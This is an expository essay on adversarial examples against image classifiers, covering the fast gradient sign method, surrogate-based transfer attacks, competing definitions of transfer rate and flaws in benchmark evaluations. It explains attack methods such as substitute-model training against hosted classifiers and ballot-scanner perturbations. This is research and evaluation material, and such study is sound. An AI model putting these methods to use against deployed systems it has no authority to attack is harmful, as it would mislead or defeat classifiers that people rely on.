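# Attack transferability: why it lacks guarantees and is hard to define

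## What an attack is, and what it means for one to transfer

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Many of these attacks transfer, meaning that an input an attacker builds to defeat one model often defeats another, even if the attacker has never seen the second model's code, parameters or training data. Companies usually keep their models' parameters secret, but this protects the models less if attacks built on other models still work.

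Researchers usually say an attack transferred if it succeeded on the second model, so nobody can apply the definition before the attack has run. Theorems about transfer exist, each under its own assumptions, but so far none appears to let an attacker or a defender work out in advance, from facts they can check, whether a given attack will succeed on a given deployed model.

### One image and one formula

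A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of 150,528 numbers. GoogLeNet, a neural network that Google researchers built to recognise objects in photographs, turns such a list into a probability for each label. For one photograph of a panda, it gave "panda" a probability of 57.7%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the numbers up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon", with a probability of 99.3%. (Both percentages appear in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.)

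Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters until it gives the right answers on labelled examples. This requires a loss, which measures how wrong each answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is near zero when the network is confident and right. The loss on the original panda image was about 0.55. After the change, the network gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss was at least 4.96.

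An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image so that the loss goes up. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the parameters, $J$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon .$$

The change $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues used the max norm, which is the largest change to any single number. If $\delta$ is within the budget, and the classifier classifies $x$ correctly but misclassifies $x+\delta$, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example.

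Without a budget, the attack would be trivial because the attacker could paint over the panda. The norm is a proxy for how people perceive the inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the two inputs as identical to the human eye. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, also require that the image keep its meaning.

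To solve the problem the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x J$. It is a list of slopes, one for each of the 150,528 numbers, and each slope is the speed at which the loss rises as that number goes up. The method behind the panda picture, the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the signs:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

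The fast gradient sign method raises each input number by $\epsilon$ where the slope of the loss is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the slope is negative. Within that limit on the change to each number, this single step maximises the loss exactly for a simple linear classifier but only approximately for a deep network. Many later attacks take a series of smaller steps instead.

Such small changes can matter partly because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the sign method shifts this total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $n = 150{,}528$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the total shifts by about $1{,}054m$, although no input changes by more than 0.007.

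Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's answer changes, and the attacker tries to push $x$ across it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker picked beforehand. The panda attack was untargeted because nobody picked "gibbon" in advance.

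### Surrogate, target and queries

An attacker needs the model's parameters $\theta$ to compute $\nabla_x J$. In the white-box setting, the attacker has them and can maximise the loss on that model directly. Otherwise, the attacker can maximise the loss on another model that does the same job, called the surrogate (or the source model in some papers), and hope that the attack also works on the model they want to defeat, called the target.

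The attacker picks $\delta$ to maximise $J(\theta_S, x+\delta, y)$, where $\theta_S$ are the surrogate's parameters. The untargeted attack transfers if $f_T(x+\delta)\neq y$, where $f_T$ is the target. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because the maximisation does not involve the target, but success depends on the target's output. The transfer rate is the share of attacks that succeed on the target, though papers compute that share by different formulas.

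In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sends the target nothing until the attack is ready. Fenaux and colleagues regard this as the most realistic threat because the attacker needs only suitable training data and one attempt. A query-based attacker instead sends trial inputs to the target and uses the labels or scores that come back to adjust the attack. This feedback makes up for not having the target's parameters, but getting it takes many requests, which a company can limit and may notice.

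The phrase "black-box attack" covers both transfer attacks and attacks that query the target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it by the attacker's lack of knowledge, adds that such an attacker might have query access, and lists transfer alongside methods that search by querying. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, makes finer distinctions. It sorts black-box attacks by the queries the attacker may make, the information the target's interface returns, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. A success rate for a "black-box attack" can therefore refer to an attacker who had no contact with the target or to one who had thousands of tries.

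### The first observations

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning; NIST traces those against linear spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep networks and observed that they transfer. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they arise because networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted this explanation by measuring more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer as part of a working attack on models that companies hosted online.

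Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the second half. For each test digit, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the first network misclassify it. This reverses the formula above by fixing the wrong answer and minimising the change. The first network misclassified all the resulting images. The differently shaped network misclassified 26.2% of them, compared with 2.6% for random noise of about the same size. The network trained on different data misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for the noise.

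So transfer did occur, but it was uncommon at that size. The researchers then enlarged the same perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the larger size still produced an error rate below 3%. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the perturbation budget is reported with it. The small perturbations probably failed so often because a minimal perturbation moves the image only just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary was slightly different.

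How well an attack transfers also depends on which model it is built on and which it is tested on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks to classify digits, one in the ordinary way and the other on a mixture of clean images and adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. Attacks built on the ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the defended one, while attacks built on the defended network produced an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one.

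The 2016 attack combined transfer with querying. The attacker starts with a small set of images (ten of each digit, in one example), queries the target for their labels, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then alters the images slightly in directions that change the substitute's output, queries the target for the new images' labels, and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target. A network at MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them.

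The 84.24% figure needs two qualifications. First, Papernot and colleagues had created the hosted models through their own accounts, so although the internals were hidden from them, they were not attacking someone else's product. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes a similar distinction between two of Google's services. The one used in the 2016 work is meant for training on a customer's own data, whereas Google trained its Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own. Second, the 2016 paper expects the target to misclassify the examples "as long as the transferability property holds" between substitute and target, and the figure is evidence that this assumption held for most of the examples in that case.

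### What a guarantee would give each side

An attacker who can query the target can test whether an attack works, but one who cannot has a single attempt, and a failure may alert the defender. Knowing beforehand whether the attack will work is therefore valuable, but past transfer rates are a poor guide. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) built attacks on five kinds of digit classifier and ran them on six. Depending on the kind of surrogate, the error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% when the target was a neural network and from 47.20% to 89.29% when it was a decision tree. Some of the spread is an artefact, because the researchers could not make the perturbations built on decision trees as large as the others (they averaged 1.05% against 11.5%). Still, an attacker who did not know the target's model type could have expected almost any error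 rate.

A defender does not know which surrogate an attacker will use. The natural test is to build attacks on a few public models, run them on the defender's own model, and count the successes. A low count is reassuring only if it also holds for surrogates outside the test. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences against adversarial examples, and found that attackers did better on average when surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Existing benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, which they estimated can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

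A defender can rule out transferred attacks on an input $x$ by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's correct answer. The proof covers every such perturbation, including transferred ones. Szegedy and colleagues described an early version. They computed a limit on how much each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input, and the product of these limits bounds how much the whole network can magnify one. If the product is small enough, there are no adversarial examples within the budget. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the limits for the eight main layers multiply to roughly 790,000, so the bound allows a tiny perturbation to change the output enormously. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but rules nothing out. Later methods produce useful certificates for some models, but Fenaux and colleagues consider them often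 impractical because of the computation they take.

Two accurate models can each be vulnerable to direct attack without being vulnerable to attacks built on the other. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows this by constructing a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. The paper also proves that certain perturbations do transfer between simple models if the data meet stated conditions.

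"Guarantee" can refer to claims of very different strength. The table lists four kinds of guarantee. The examples for the rate and instance guarantees are invented to show what such a result would look like.

| Guarantee | What the proof establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some transferable attack exists | Two linear classifiers that choose between "panda" and "gibbon" and both answer "panda" for $x$ share an adversarial example, unless their weights point in exactly opposite directions, given a large enough budget and no other limit on the input. |
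| Conditional | Attacks transfer if the models or the data satisfy stated assumptions | Under the conditions of Tramèr and colleagues, shifting an input along the difference between the averages of two classes defeats several simple kinds of model. |
| Rate | Average success over a distribution of inputs or models stays above or below some figure | If surrogate and target both come from the same training procedure with different random starting points, at least 60% of attacks succeed on average. |
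| Instance | A bound holds for one named attack on one named target | This altered panda, built on GoogLeNet, will make this company's photo classifier give a wrong answer. |

An existence guarantee may not help anyone find the attack. A rate guarantee does not establish whether a particular attack will transfer, and it can be vacuous, as when a theorem proves only that the success rate is at least 0%. An attacker with a single attempt would want an instance guarantee. These kinds can also overlap, since a bound on a rate or on a single attack usually comes with assumptions, and its usefulness then depends on who can check them. A defender can check a condition on the target's gradients, but an attacker without access to the target cannot. The attacker can check a condition on the surrogate, which the defender cannot.

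## Success on a second model as a definition, and where it breaks down

Researchers measure an attack's success on the second model in at least four ways, and the results can differ by 20 percentage points on the same experiment.

### Four formulas and one experiment

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images that the surrogate and the target had both classified correctly. The surrogate misclassifies 800 of the altered images, and the target misclassifies 380. Of those 380, the surrogate also misclassifies 320 and classifies the other 60 correctly.

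| | Target wrong | Target right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate wrong | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Surrogate right | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, write the condition for transfer as an implication. With $x'$ for the altered image, it reads

$$f_S(x')\neq f_S(x)\;\rightarrow\; f_T(x')\neq f_T(x),$$

or in words: if the surrogate changes its answer, so does the target. In logic, an implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so only the 480 images that defeat the surrogate alone violate it. The other 520 satisfy it, including 140 on which the attack achieved nothing against either model, and the transfer rate comes to 52%. An attack too feeble to change a single one of the surrogate's answers would score 100%. Katzir and Elovici escape this absurdity because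 they apply the condition to images that already defeat the surrogate, but anyone who borrows the formula without that restriction inherits the problem.

A few lines later, the same paper defines an indicator that equals 1 only if both models change their answers. By this measure, 320 of the 1,000 attacks (32%) transfer.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral dissertation, uses a conditional probability instead:

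$$P\big[f_T(x')\neq y \;\big|\; f_S(x)=f_T(x)=y,\; f_S(x')\neq y\big].$$

This rate counts only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that the surrogate misclassified after it. It is 320 out of 800, or 40%.

The simplest formula ignores the surrogate. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, study classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They define transferability as one minus the target's accuracy on the altered images, which here gives 38%. Two large benchmarks of image attacks use the same quantity under the name "attack success rate": Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.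 (A few papers do not count successes at all. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), for instance, defines transferability as the target's loss on the altered input.)

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny objects that the joint count mixes transfer with the accuracy of the models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. Suppose a second attack defeats the surrogate on only 400 of the 1,000 images and both models on 200. Its joint rate is 20%, below the first attack's 32%, but its conditional rate is 50%, above the first attack's 40%. The conditional rate has its own bias, though. A weak attack defeats the surrogate only on the images that are easiest to push over the boundary. Those images may also be easy to push over the target's boundary, which could account for some of the 50%.

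None of the four percentages measures how strongly the two models' failures are correlated. In the first experiment, the target fails on 40% of the 800 images that defeat the surrogate, but it also fails on 30% of the other 200. If the models failed independently, about 304 images would defeat both, because the target fails on 38% of all the images. The actual number is 320, only 16 more, so saying that "40% of attacks transferred" makes the link sound much stronger than it is.

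The choice of formula matters more for some attacks than for others. Wang and colleagues built attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from a set of 1,000 images. The fast gradient sign method produced an error rate of 49.2% on ResNet-50, the surrogate, and 54.6% on another network, VGG-16, the target, so at least 54 images caused errors on the target but not on the surrogate. Given only these two percentages, anywhere from 38 to 492 images could have caused errors on both models, so the conditional rate could be anywhere between 8% and 100%. When the attack took ten smaller steps instead of one, the error rates were 99.6% and 36.5%, and the conditional rate has to lie between 36.2% and 36.6%. The joint, conditional and accuracy formulas give nearly the same result when an attack almost always succeeds on the surrogate, but they can differ widely when the attack is weak or the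 surrogate resists it.

### Four hard cases

An attack's success rate on a second model can include errors the model was already making. Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They chose photographs that four standard networks all classify correctly, but the networks with defences still got some wrong before any attack. Two adversarially trained networks had initial error rates of 22.2% and 18.6%. The benchmark's baseline attack, projected gradient descent (the sign method repeated in small steps), had "success rates" of 22.1% and 18.6% on these two networks, so it caused no net increase in errors.

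An attack can have a positive transfer rate even when it makes the target more accurate. One of the defences in that benchmark, NRP, is a network that tries to remove perturbations from an image before the classifier receives it. With NRP in place, the classifier's error rate was 9.8% on clean images and 2.0% on images from an attack called GAP. The classifier therefore got at least 390 of the 5,000 photographs wrong when they were clean and right after the attack, yet the accuracy formula still gives the attack a transfer rate of 2%. This is probably because NRP, which was trained on similar smooth perturbations, damages a clean image more than one with the kind of pattern it learned to remove.

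The newer benchmark by Wang and colleagues appears to show the same effect. Replacing the ten-step sign attack with the stronger RAP attack raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 87.8%, but on an adversarially trained target only from 39.7% to 42.9%. Such a small rise would be expected if the target made most of those errors even without an attack. The conditional formula excludes such errors by counting only images that both models classified correctly before the attack.

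An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and Zhao and colleagues note that many directions, including random ones, will produce one. If random noise of the same size defeats the target just as often as the attack does, the surrogate gave the attacker no advantage. Noise does not explain the results of the 2013 digit experiments, because it caused fewer than half as many errors as the transferred attacks. Noise is harder to rule out for the ballots, because Acharya and colleagues printed and scanned their altered images, and each pass adds different noise.

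One of their networks, ResNet20, withstood all five query-based attacks when the images were printed, but images built to defeat a different network produced an error rate of 0.6% on it. They consider this important because it shows that ResNet20 is not perfectly robust. If the rate comes from one of their usual sets of 500 images, it amounts to three bubbles. ResNet20 had classified all 1,000 clean scans correctly, so it probably would not have made these errors anyway. But the altered images had been printed and scanned twice, once before the attack and once after, so a fair comparison would use unaltered images that had also been printed and scanned twice.

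The definition breaks down when the perturbation changes the correct answer. Katzir and Elovici point out that calling an answer incorrect assumes that somebody knows the correct one, and for an altered input usually nobody has checked. (For text, someone may have to judge whether the attack succeeded at all.) Researchers normally assume that the original label still holds because the perturbation is small. Acharya and colleagues also tried the largest possible budget, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value and so draw a filled bubble over a blank one. Both classifiers would then correctly answer "filled", yet every formula would record a successful transfer. For their main results, Acharya and colleagues used limits that a panel of six election-security experts had set by majority vote, based on what the experts could see in print.

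Few image experiments have such a panel, and a norm is a loose substitute. Zhao and colleagues gave all 23 of their transfer attacks the same max-norm limit of 16/255, but almost all of them changed the images more visibly than the baseline did on several measures.

The labels can also be too fine-grained. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that many ImageNet categories are very similar in meaning, and that attacks on images of one dog breed mostly changed the label to another breed. When attacks were transferred between models, a large share of the wrong labels had already been among the top five predictions for the unaltered image. The success rate gives a change from one terrier to another the same weight as a change from a panda to a bus. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded how far the correct label fell in the target model's ranking. Against DenseNet-121,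 an attack called DI succeeded on 99.0% of images and left the correct label at rank 118 on average. Another attack, FIA, succeeded on 97.5% but pushed the correct label down to rank 399.

*The target is a copy of the surrogate.* Every attack that defeats one model then defeats the other, so the conditional rate is 100% even though no attack has transferred to a different model. Real evaluations can come close to this case. Three of the defences that Zhao and colleagues tested only process the image before passing it to a ResNet classifier, and ResNet-50 was also their surrogate for most attacks. They chose this setup to separate the effect of a defence from the effect of differences between models. The baseline attack succeeded 98.2% to 100% of the time against these three defences, compared with 79.6% against the undefended DenseNet-121. The higher figures therefore reflect something close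 to a direct attack and are not typical transfer rates.

Partial copies are common too, like the substitute networks in the 2016 attack. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on separate data depends partly on luck, whereas one who trains it to mimic the target can raise the success rate with more effort. In the second case, the position of the decision boundary transfers from the target to the surrogate before the attack begins. This transfer does not always succeed. Acharya and colleagues trained a surrogate on each ballot classifier's own outputs and then attacked with a max-norm limit of 16/255. In the digital tests, half the altered images defeated ResNet20, and none defeated CaiT, a much larger network.

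### From a joint outcome to a shared cause

The word "transfer" suggests more than any of these formulas measures. The argument against reading a success count as evidence of a common flaw goes like this:

1. To say that an attack transferred is to suggest that whatever made it work on the surrogate also made it work on the target.
2. A success count records at most that both models gave wrong answers to the same altered image.
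3. Two models can give wrong answers to the same image for one reason or for two.
4. So nobody can tell from the count alone whether the models share a weakness or each have their own.

One could define "transfer" as just success on a second model, but many authors do not use it that way. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) measure transfer by the success rate, then write that highly transferable attacks indicate "the exploitation of fundamental vulnerabilities rather than model-specific weaknesses". That may well be true of many attacks, but it does not follow from the success rate. Tramèr and colleagues also start from the observation that one example defeats several models, but they then estimate how many independent directions defeat each model (about 25) and how far these sets of directions overlap between models. They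 base their case for a shared weakness on this overlap.

The third premise needs an example. Suppose a surrogate recognises animals by the texture of their fur, and an attack adds a faint gibbon-like texture to an image of a panda. One target also relies on texture and misclassifies the image for the same reason as the surrogate. A second target relies on outlines and misclassifies it because the added texture happens to blur the edge between the panda's black and white patches. Both errors count equally as successful transfers, but training networks to ignore faint textures would protect the surrogate and the first target but not the second.

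Zhao and colleagues report a similar result. An attack called CDA succeeded 3.9% of the time when the NRP network cleaned the images first and 62.0% of the time when another purifier, DiffPure, did. The baseline attack showed the reverse pattern, with 78.9% success against NRP and 13.1% against DiffPure. Whether these targets failed depended heavily on which patterns the purifier could remove, and the surrogate had no purifier. The classifier behind the purifier may still have shared a weakness with the surrogate, but that would be only part of the cause.

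An attack that fools two models can produce a different wrong label on each, which complicates defining transfer as success on the second model. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) compared these labels on small image collections with ten categories each, using only images that both models had classified correctly and whose attacked versions fooled the surrogate. Most of the attacks that also fooled the target produced the same wrong label on both models, and target models that failed more often also made more of these same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. But in one-step targeted attacks on the STL-10 collection, about 20% of the images drew a different wrong label from a network with the same architecture and starting weights as the surrogate. Different mistakes occurred even between a network and an earlier stage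 of its own training. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

However, different wrong answers do not prove separate causes. Waseda and colleagues attribute them to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to a person. An altered cat photograph might contain some patterns that go with dogs and some that go with frogs, and one network might answer "dog" and another "frog" because they weight these patterns differently. Both networks are relying on non-robust features from the same perturbation, which is arguably the same weakness. Matching wrong answers do not prove a shared cause either. Ballot classifiers have only two labels, so any two classifiers that misread the same bubble must give the same wrong answer.

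A higher success count also does not mean that the models are more alike. Zhao and colleagues took one surrogate and five modified versions of it, and measured how similar each one's outputs were to the target's. The versions whose attacks transferred better were mostly less similar to the target. Six surrogates are too few to establish a general rule, but enough to show that we cannot infer similarity from the success rate.

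### Subtracting a baseline

An obvious repair is to count only the success that noise would not have achieved. Write $\eta$ for random noise of the same size as the perturbation $\delta$, and define the excess as

$$E = P\big[f_T(x+\delta)\neq y\big]-P\big[f_T(x+\eta)\neq y\big].$$

For the 2013 digit experiments, this measure gives 23.6 points for the network with a different shape and 3.5 points for the network trained on different data. It handles the noise case by construction. It also removes most errors that the target was making anyway, because the same images appear in both terms. The adversarially trained networks in the 2022 benchmark would probably score near zero against the baseline attack.

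Comparing an attack with random noise does not resolve the other hard cases. A second model that is a copy of the surrogate still gives a score close to the maximum. Random noise never fills in a blank ballot bubble, so a perturbation that fills one in keeps its full excess. The definition must also specify what "the same size" means. Random noise that moves every pixel by the full budget has the same max norm as an attack that barely changes many pixels, but it changes the image more in total, so the excess would be too low.

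The repair does not separate shared causes from separate ones either. Noise would not draw gibbon fur on the imaginary panda or selectively blur its outline, so both targets would still show an excess over the noise control. A tougher control would give each image a perturbation computed for a different image. That would isolate what the attack gained from tailoring the perturbation to each image, but it would also penalise some effective attacks. CDA puts nearly the same pattern on every photograph, and the network that Zhao and colleagues tested labelled almost all of the results "harp". Such an attack would have almost no excess over the tougher control, even though it is effective.

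Another candidate is the gap in the first experiment between the target's failure rate on images that defeated the surrogate (40%) and its failure rate on images that did not (30%). This gap measures how far the two models fail on the same images, but not how much the attacker gained from the surrogate. A perturbation can raise the loss on both models and cross the target's boundary while falling just short of the surrogate's. In that case the surrogate's gradient helped the attack even though the surrogate's answer never changed. Some of the images that defeated VGG-16 but not ResNet-50 may have been of this kind. The gap can also arise without any common flaw, if some images are blurry or ambiguous and both models are close to a mistake on them from the start.

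### What the plain definition is good for

An attacker who wants a scanner to misread ballots does not care why it misreads them. For that purpose, only success on the target matters, and that is what the plain definition measures. Anyone who can see the target's answers and knows the correct ones can apply the definition without examining the internals of either model.

Another reason to keep the definition by outcome is that it leaves the explanation for transfer open to testing. If the definition required a shared weakness, "attacks transfer because models share weaknesses" would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

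The plain definition is enough to record how much harm particular attacks did to a particular target, as long as the target's error rate on clean images is reported alongside, and to check whether a defence reduced that harm. It is not enough to predict whether fixing one model will protect another, because that depends on why each model failed. Anyone combining several models by vote needs to know how often they fail together, which cannot be worked out from the target's accuracy alone. Publishing all four cells of the table for each pair of models would take little effort and would let readers compute whichever rate they need.

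### Comparing attacks fairly

Zhao and colleagues found that researchers often compared attacks unfairly. They would add a new technique to a stack of older ones and report the combined result, without testing the new technique against similar ones on equal terms. This happened even though ranking attacks seems like the easiest use of a success rate, since the researcher can hold the targets fixed and only the order matters.

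Their clearest example concerns attacks that randomly transform the image before computing each gradient. DI, for instance, resizes the image and pads the edges. Averaging the gradient over more transformed copies improves transfer but takes more computation, and earlier papers had compared methods that used different numbers of copies. In their comparison, all five methods used the same number, and DI, the oldest, beat the other four. They also criticised the field for testing mostly against undefended models or weak defences, and for treating the norm limit as the only measure of whether anyone would notice the attack.

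Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred attacks and again found methods that failed to beat established baselines. In their tests of attacks that use four surrogates at once, the oldest method, which averages the surrogates' predictions, had a mean success rate of 66.8% over 13 models. Five of the seven later methods scored lower. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that methods which adjust the weight of each surrogate or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging. But three of the four methods they cite for this have lower means than plain averaging, and the fourth is ahead by only 0.3 points. The 13 models also include the four surrogates, and success on those is not transfer. Over the other nine models, plain averaging had a mean success rate of 52.2%, and the same three methods still scored lower.

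Some of the problems Wang and colleagues list are mundane. The software library that many researchers use has replaced its ResNet weights with versions that resist attacks better, so two papers that attack "ResNet-50" may have attacked different models. Many papers test altered images with arbitrary decimal pixel values, but a real attacker would usually have to save the image to a file, which rounds those values. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images in an ordinary format such as PNG or JPG before testing. They also ask papers to report how much computation each attack uses, since many recent gains came from calculating more gradients.

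The choice of models can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate transfer. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, retested 12 methods on 18 models of four types and concluded that researchers often overestimate transfer because they had mainly tested between convolutional networks, which share a basic design. Fenaux and colleagues found that leaving out defended surrogates leads to underestimates, by a factor of 2.15 on ImageNet. Both findings can be right because an average over models depends on how many of each kind the researcher included. In the 2022 benchmark, for example, the one attack with an adversarially trained surrogate succeeded on 62.0% of images against an adversarially trained target, where no other attack exceeded 26%, but it did slightly worse than the baseline against the undefended DenseNet-121.

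Even DI's good results may not hold in every setting. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that randomly resizing the image helps transfer in some settings and hurts it in others, and proposes a low-compute test of the gradients to tell which applies. A defender who always includes resizing, assuming it strengthens the attack, may be testing against a weaker attack than a careful opponent would use.

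## Why an average transfer rate does not predict a single attack

A transfer rate is an average over test images, the attacks built on them and the target models. It can be of very little help to an attacker who wants to know whether one altered image will defeat one particular model.

### How the same average can arise

Suppose an attacker tries 100 attacks on each of 100 targets, and 3,600 of the 10,000 trials succeed. The transfer rate is 36% in all of these cases:

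| Pattern of successes | What the attacker could find out beforehand |
|---|---|
| 36 attacks defeat every target, and 64 defeat none | Trying an attack on any one target shows how it will do on all the others. |
| 36 targets fall to every attack, and 64 fall to none | Only the identity of the target matters, so choosing between attacks is pointless. |
| Each attack defeats 36 targets at random | Results on one target are no guide to another. |

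"This attack transfers" can mean that the attack defeats one other model, most models of some kind, or all of them. General claims about attacks are also ambiguous, because their meaning depends on the order of "some" and "every". With $D(a,t)$ for "attack $a$ defeats target $t$", compare

$$\exists a\,\forall t\; D(a,t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall t\,\exists a\; D(a,t).$$

The left-hand formula means that a single attack defeats every target. The right-hand formula means only that every target has some attack that defeats it, possibly a different one for each target. If each attack defeats 36 targets at random, the right-hand claim is almost certainly true and the left-hand claim is false. Someone with one attempt at an unknown target would need the left-hand claim to be true, or at least an attack that defeats most targets. However, "most targets" is undefined until someone decides which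 targets to count.

### No agreed population of targets

Researchers have not agreed on which target models to include in the average. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, criticised earlier evaluations for using too few surrogates and targets, and compared more than 30 methods on 25 popular ImageNet models. Those 25 are a better sample of the models researchers use, but companies may deploy quite different ones and often keep them secret. A plain average also gives an unused network the same weight as one that screens millions of uploads.

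The choice of target models can change both the average transfer rate and which attack looks best. When *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* added transformers and two less common network types to the usual convolutional targets, the ranking of the attack methods changed.

### One hundred targets that differ only by chance

Katzir and Elovici avoided much of this problem by choosing a very narrow population of targets. The targets had the same architecture and training data as the surrogate and differed only in their random initial weights. The experiments, from 2021, used small networks and small images, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to current models. But because each attack was tested on 100 targets, the results show how success varies from one attack to the next.

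By definition, an attack transfers only if the original image and the altered one lie on different sides of a decision boundary in the target. The boundary's position depends on the training data, the training algorithm and the random starting weights. Katzir and Elovici argue that where training data are sparse, training barely changes what the starting weights produced, so the boundary's position there is a matter of chance. An attacker may know the data and the algorithm but cannot know the starting weights, and so cannot predict where the boundary lies in those regions.

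In the first experiment, they trained a surrogate on MNIST, built 100 attacks on each of 1,000 test images, and tried all 100,000 altered images on the 100 targets. On average, an attack made 8% of the targets misclassify the image, and only 2% of the targets gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate, which they count as targeted transfer. The second experiment used VGG-19 networks and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 100 attacks on each of 100 photographs. The averages rose to 36% for untargeted transfer and 23% for targeted transfer.

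In both experiments, success depended more on the original image than on the particular perturbation. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the attacks' success rates was 18 percentage points across all attacks but averaged 2 points among attacks on the same image. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45 and 19 points. But different attacks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph sometimes succeeded against different sets of targets.

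Katzir and Elovici next trained two VGG-19 surrogates from different random starts, ran the attack on each with identical settings, and checked whether the matching attacks had the same outcome on the targets. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted, mostly because many attacks failed from both surrogates. When they excluded the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. The untargeted figures also imply that only about 27% of the outcomes could have involved a success from either surrogate, whereas attacks from a single surrogate had succeeded 36% of the time in the previous experiment. The architecture and data had not changed, so the surrogate's random starting weights may affect even the average transfer rate.

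In the last experiment, they tried the MNIST attacks on 100 random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. The average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% on the neural networks. They give no figure for random noise, so it is unclear how much of the 74% is due to the surrogate. The correlation between an attack's success rate on the forests and its rate on the networks was only 0.24.

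Katzir and Elovici concluded that without the target's parameters, it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a given attack will transfer, and that attackers who need to succeed will therefore seldom rely on transfer. For example, even an 80% chance of success is too low for a traveller trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Other researchers still cite the result as established. For instance, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) credits Katzir and Elovici with demonstrating that reliable prediction is nearly impossible.

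### Does the evidence support "practically impossible"?

Katzir and Elovici inferred that attacks are unpredictable mainly from how much the success rates varied, without building a predictor and measuring its errors. But wide variation between attacks can make prediction easier. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, 36 defeat every target and 64 defeat none. The standard deviation of their success rates is 48 points, the highest possible for an average of 36%, yet testing an attack on one target is enough to predict whether it will defeat the others.

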